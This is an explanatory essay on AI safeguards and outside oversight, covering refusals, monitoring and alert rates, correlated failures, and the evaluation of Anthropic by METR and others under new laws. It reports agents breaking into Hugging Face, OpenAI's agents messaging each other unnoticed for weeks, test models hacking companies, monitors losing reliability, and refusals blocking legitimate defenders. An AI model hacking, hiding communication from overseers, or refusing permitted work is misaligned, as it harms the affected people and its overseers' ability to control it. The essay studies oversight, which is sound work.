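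Refusals can also leave defenders worse off than attackers. While agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July, the company tried to use American models to investigate and defend itself, but the models' restrictions hindered this work, so it turned to Chinese open-source models instead. The attacking agents were also American models, but they were running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

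This is a serious objection to filters that judge only the request, because a defender and a criminal may ask the same question about the same malicious code. Access tiers for vetted professionals are a sensible answer, provided that companies sign up before they need them. A small firm already under attack can't wait for Anthropic to approve its application. It will probably still fall back on open-weight models, which is an argument for them that people who worry about misuse should take seriously.

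### How much a model helps someone without training

The case for restricting access also depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

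Written answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because someone can have good instructions and still fail in the lab. The trial tested lab performance directly, so it is better evidence than a quiz about laboratory methods. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little practical help, and that blocking every biology question would have prevented little harm at the time.

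But a trial that finds no significant difference can still have missed a real one. Suppose 8 of about 76 people completed the tasks without AI, and 15 of a second group of the same size completed them with it. The success rate would have nearly doubled, but by the usual standard researchers could not have ruled out chance. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack. Most importantly, it tested models that are now well over a year old. Someone who wants to relax the restrictions on a current model needs a new trial with that model.

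### What a monitor watches

A monitor can examine the commands an agent runs, the sites it contacts and the payments it sends, as well as its chain of thought. People can't keep up with that much text, so companies typically have another frontier model review it, alongside ordinary network security tools, as AISI explains. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should reveal mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Monitoring therefore helps with both kinds of trust.

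An alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, and it does more good the earlier it comes. If a monitor flags the invoice agent's payment before the money leaves, software can hold the payment until a clerk checks it. If the alert comes an hour later, the clerk can stop the agent and ask the bank to recall the money. After a month, the alert may only help explain what went wrong. Checking every action beforehand gives the best protection but slows the agent down, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

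Monitoring is hard when harmful actions are rare, even for a good monitor. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It would then flag about 1,009 actions a day, of which only nine are harmful.

Real alerts: 9 a day.

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 a day.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, or the work of about ten full-time people, who would soon get used to clicking "approve" without reading. A second, more careful AI reviewer could reduce this work. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and one of the nine real alerts, people would see about 58 alerts a day, and roughly one in seven would be real. The company would miss two harmful actions a day instead of one, but its reviewers might read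 the alerts they receive.

In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Better monitors may make up for some of this, but if a company relies on monitoring alone, its protection could weaken as its agents get more capable.

### Models that run without safeguards inside companies

The people who build a model often use it without the filters and monitors that are switched on for customers. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who told reporters at the end of September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that internal safeguards "have not been deployed". Chan thought that switched-off safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he did not name any.

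The companies' statements support Chan. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off in the July test, and Anthropic said the models that hacked three companies during tests had lacked the monitoring and filters used on public versions. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

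Testers have a good reason to switch off a model's refusals, which would hide what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can let an agent attack the practice target and raise an alarm only when it contacts anything else. Monitoring becomes more important as a test gives the model more freedom.

After its own incident, in which agents acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened their internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. Even an organisation dedicated to AI safety did not have all of them in place before the incident.

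### When several layers fail together

Developers usually answer doubts about any one safeguard by pointing to the others. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that each layer still misses 10%, but that half of those misses come from a weakness all three share. In 5% of cases the shared weakness defeats every layer at once. In the other 95%, each layer fails independently about 5.3% of the time (5 ÷ 95), so the total is

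0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 50 get through instead of one. More layers barely help:

| Layers | Missed if the layers are independent | Missed with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

Testing the layers separately would give the same 10% in both cases. Only a test of the whole system can reveal the difference, and it has to include the kind of case that defeats every layer.

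Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. A filter, a monitor and a second reviewer built on the same model may all misread the same situation. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read transcripts for METR often took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which makes a monitor less reliable. A single configuration mistake can also disable several layers, as can a manager who orders them switched off for a test.

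A different kind of layer helps more than another of the same kind. In the example, replacing one of the three with a layer that misses 10% but doesn't share the weakness would cut the total from 5% to about 0.5%. For the invoice agent, this layer might be a payment limit enforced by the bank. The limit applies however persuasively the agent explains a payment.

### What safeguards cost

Delay is the most visible drawback. AISI reported its incident in August and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. During such a pause, a government learns less about new models. Holding back Mythos Preview also kept it from defenders outside Glasswing, including small companies that couldn't afford their own security researchers. A delay is justified only if it prevents enough harm to make up for the help that people go without.

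Refusals do the most harm to people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, as Hugging Face found. The harm is also easy to overlook, because a developer can count blocked requests but rarely learns what users would have done with the answers.

The effect on privacy is harder to measure. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, a consultancy's guide for companies, reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days and that customers can't opt out. If a law firm sends Fable 5 a confidential contract, Anthropic will therefore hold a copy for a month. Anthropic has also promised to report malicious activity to the government, which gives the firm another reason to read the terms carefully.

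The records are useful because some misconduct is visible only across many sessions or after the damage is done. Even 30 days of records can be too little. The first known message between OpenAI's agents dated from May, and OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, so a month's records would have missed the earliest messages. Keeping records only for dangerous sessions would protect more people's privacy, but a company often can't tell which sessions were dangerous until long after they end.

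## Who should check the developers

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to switch their safeguards on, how long to keep records and whom to tell when something fails. There are four main ways to check those decisions, and they differ in what the checker can see and do:

| | What the checker sees | Independence | Power to stop a release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
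| Self-assessment | Everything | None | Full, because the developer is the checker | The developer |
| Invited evaluators | What the developer supplies for one review | A separate organisation, but one that needs the next invitation | None | Often the developer, through a veto or redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Nearly what an employee sees | The same, with closer daily contact | None | The evaluator, though the developer may redact secrets |
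| Audits required by law | Whatever the law entitles them to see | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Only if the law gives it to someone | Depends on the law |

Self-assessments can be surprisingly candid. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company's August 2026 report for including a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. But the praise presumes that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst, which readers of a self-assessment can't check.

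Invited evaluators can be blunt. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose size and wording made it poor evidence about risk. But the developer may control what evaluators publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything it liked. It did neither, but a less scrupulous company might. If evaluators wrote six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and companies vetoed half of the critical ones, 75% of the published reviews would be favourable instead of 60%.

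Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for giving outside evaluators more access inside AI companies. Testing a finished model shortly before release misses what the model did inside the company before then, and reveals little about the company's monitors and procedures. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release test would never have examined them.

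### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside review of a frontier developer so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models for the analysis.

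On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clearly stated problem and an answer that can be graded. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

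That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by roughly 20% without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

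METR also said that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own calculation came to 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is trivial, but two was the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, so it mattered whether the public thought the company had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

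### What voluntary access achieved

The case for voluntary access is that Anthropic shared this material although no law required it to. The company let METR see scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump, whereas the internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and published a finding that contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it based this on its own expectations, and METR's report may not have been the cause.

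The case against this kind of outside assessment is that almost nobody else can check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It still acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could also refuse individual requests from METR. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to.

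Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details from competitors, and not just a commercial one, because publishing a recipe for faster research would worsen the race that worries METR. But it could still give the full version to a government body that keeps it secret. Mowshowitz, who thanks Anthropic for allowing the study, wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

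When access is voluntary, evaluators also learn most about the companies that least need watching, because a developer with something serious to hide can decline to take part. Anthropic's openness is no evidence of what METR would find at a developer that declined.

### How embedded evaluation has begun

In October, Anthropic started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, which is an improvement on the terms of the earlier reviews.

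Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, and has had early talks with Hugging Face. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents these steps as following both Amodei's September promise and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

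OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says they meet the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment.

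Narrower access can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. These exercises probably improved safety more directly than a general report could, because the companies learned which vulnerabilities to fix.

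### Whether the evaluators are independent

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the evaluators are independent enough of the companies they assess. Gyges (2026) asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

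Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

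Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's more detailed standard has gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It also can't deal with the prospect of future access, which gives an evaluator who wants to be invited back a reason to go easy on the company, even if no money changes hands. This is the most serious complaint because it applies even to an evaluator with no personal ties.

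Other critics suspect the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties might lead evaluators to exaggerate the danger, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the bias of others who might play it down because they hope for a job at Anthropic.

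METR's record counts against the cruder accusations. It has publicly told Anthropic that one report did not support its conclusion and that another understated the acceleration. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But it does need their cooperation, which puts pressure on it. A rule under which someone other than the companies chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access would remove that pressure, even if METR's staff kept the same friends.

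### What the law now requires

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for the companies it covers. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

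| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | All providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for the most capable, by default those above 10²⁵ operations |
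| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Register; publish a safety framework | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it, reduce serious risks and secure it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
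| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other state laws but goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) notes that this is the first such requirement in any state.

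The penalties differ enormously. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of that revenue, while a 3% fine is $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that the California and New York laws give nobody. Those two laws mainly require companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

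California's definition of an incident covers death or injury from a model that escapes control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so whether a company must report one like it would depend on that last clause, and lawyers could argue about it for a long time. The reporting deadlines are also of little use until the company notices the incident, and OpenAI took weeks to investigate its agents' messages.

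The state laws also rely heavily on the companies' own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, observe that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies accountable, and ask what they commit companies to do. If a company must pay a fine for breaking its own rules, the easiest way to comply is to write vaguer ones. An auditor who checks a company only against its framework would have to pass it even if the commitments it kept were worthless.

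### The dispute in Congress

Congress could replace this patchwork or add to it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. Licensing would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator. It would also let the government decide who may criticise AI companies, and a hostile administration could use that power to exclude METR. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

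The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show, because testing can't prove that a rare failure will happen soon, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. But in June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone for over two weeks, which is a fair argument for involving a judge. A better rule might let officials halt a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion, but require a court's approval for a longer halt.

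The draft would also override some state laws. Developers would prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, and customers might too. But if the national rule is weak, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei wrote that states should stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

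### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund. Companies would be paying their own examiners, but through a shared fund rather than a fee from one company to one evaluator. If the body assigned evaluators and paid them from that fund, an evaluator who criticised Google would lose no income and would get its next assignment from the body, not from Google.

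American stockbrokers already work under such an arrangement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets most of its money from fees and fines on the firms it regulates, and it can expel them from the business. It has this power because the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. An AI standards body without compulsory membership would be much weaker, since a developer that disliked its findings could leave. Even if membership were compulsory, the largest companies would have the most staff to spare for the committees that write the standards.

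### The case against mandatory checks

The simplest objection to audits is their cost, which the revenue thresholds in the state laws partly address. A $20 million audit would cost a developer with just over $500 million in revenue about 4% of that revenue, while a startup would pay nothing. But the thresholds also exempt a small developer with a very capable model.

Established companies may also shape audits in their own favor. A company that has worked with METR for years already knows how to satisfy an examiner and will probably help define what the audit covers. A newcomer would then have to copy the established companies' methods even if it had found safer ones. This is a reason to have the law require results rather than particular methods where possible, and to keep the companies' current evaluators from designing it alone.

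The shortage of qualified assessors is harder to solve. METR's study took about 27.5 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). One study of that size at each of ten developers would need about six people working full time for a year, and ten studies at each would need about 60. Accounting has far more auditors than that, but these assessors would have to understand frontier training and turn down job offers from the companies they inspect. The EU's voluntary code excuses a company from using outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none who qualify.

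Each assessor with deep access is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models from METR in one incident and probed METR's public systems in another. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would have much more reason to target an evaluator that held the evidence Anthropic redacted.

The most fundamental objection is that talk of auditing may be premature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and favours outside scrutiny, raises this worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Financial auditors check standard statements by settled methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a law required a verdict anyway, auditors would tend to check whatever was easy to check, and a company could present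 a clean audit as proof of safety.

This is a strong argument against pass-or-fail audits now, but a much weaker one against compulsory access. Lawmakers could first require developers to give a public authority the evidence that METR saw but readers did not, then add pass-or-fail verdicts once assessors agree on what to measure. In Illinois, the first audits begin in little more than a year.
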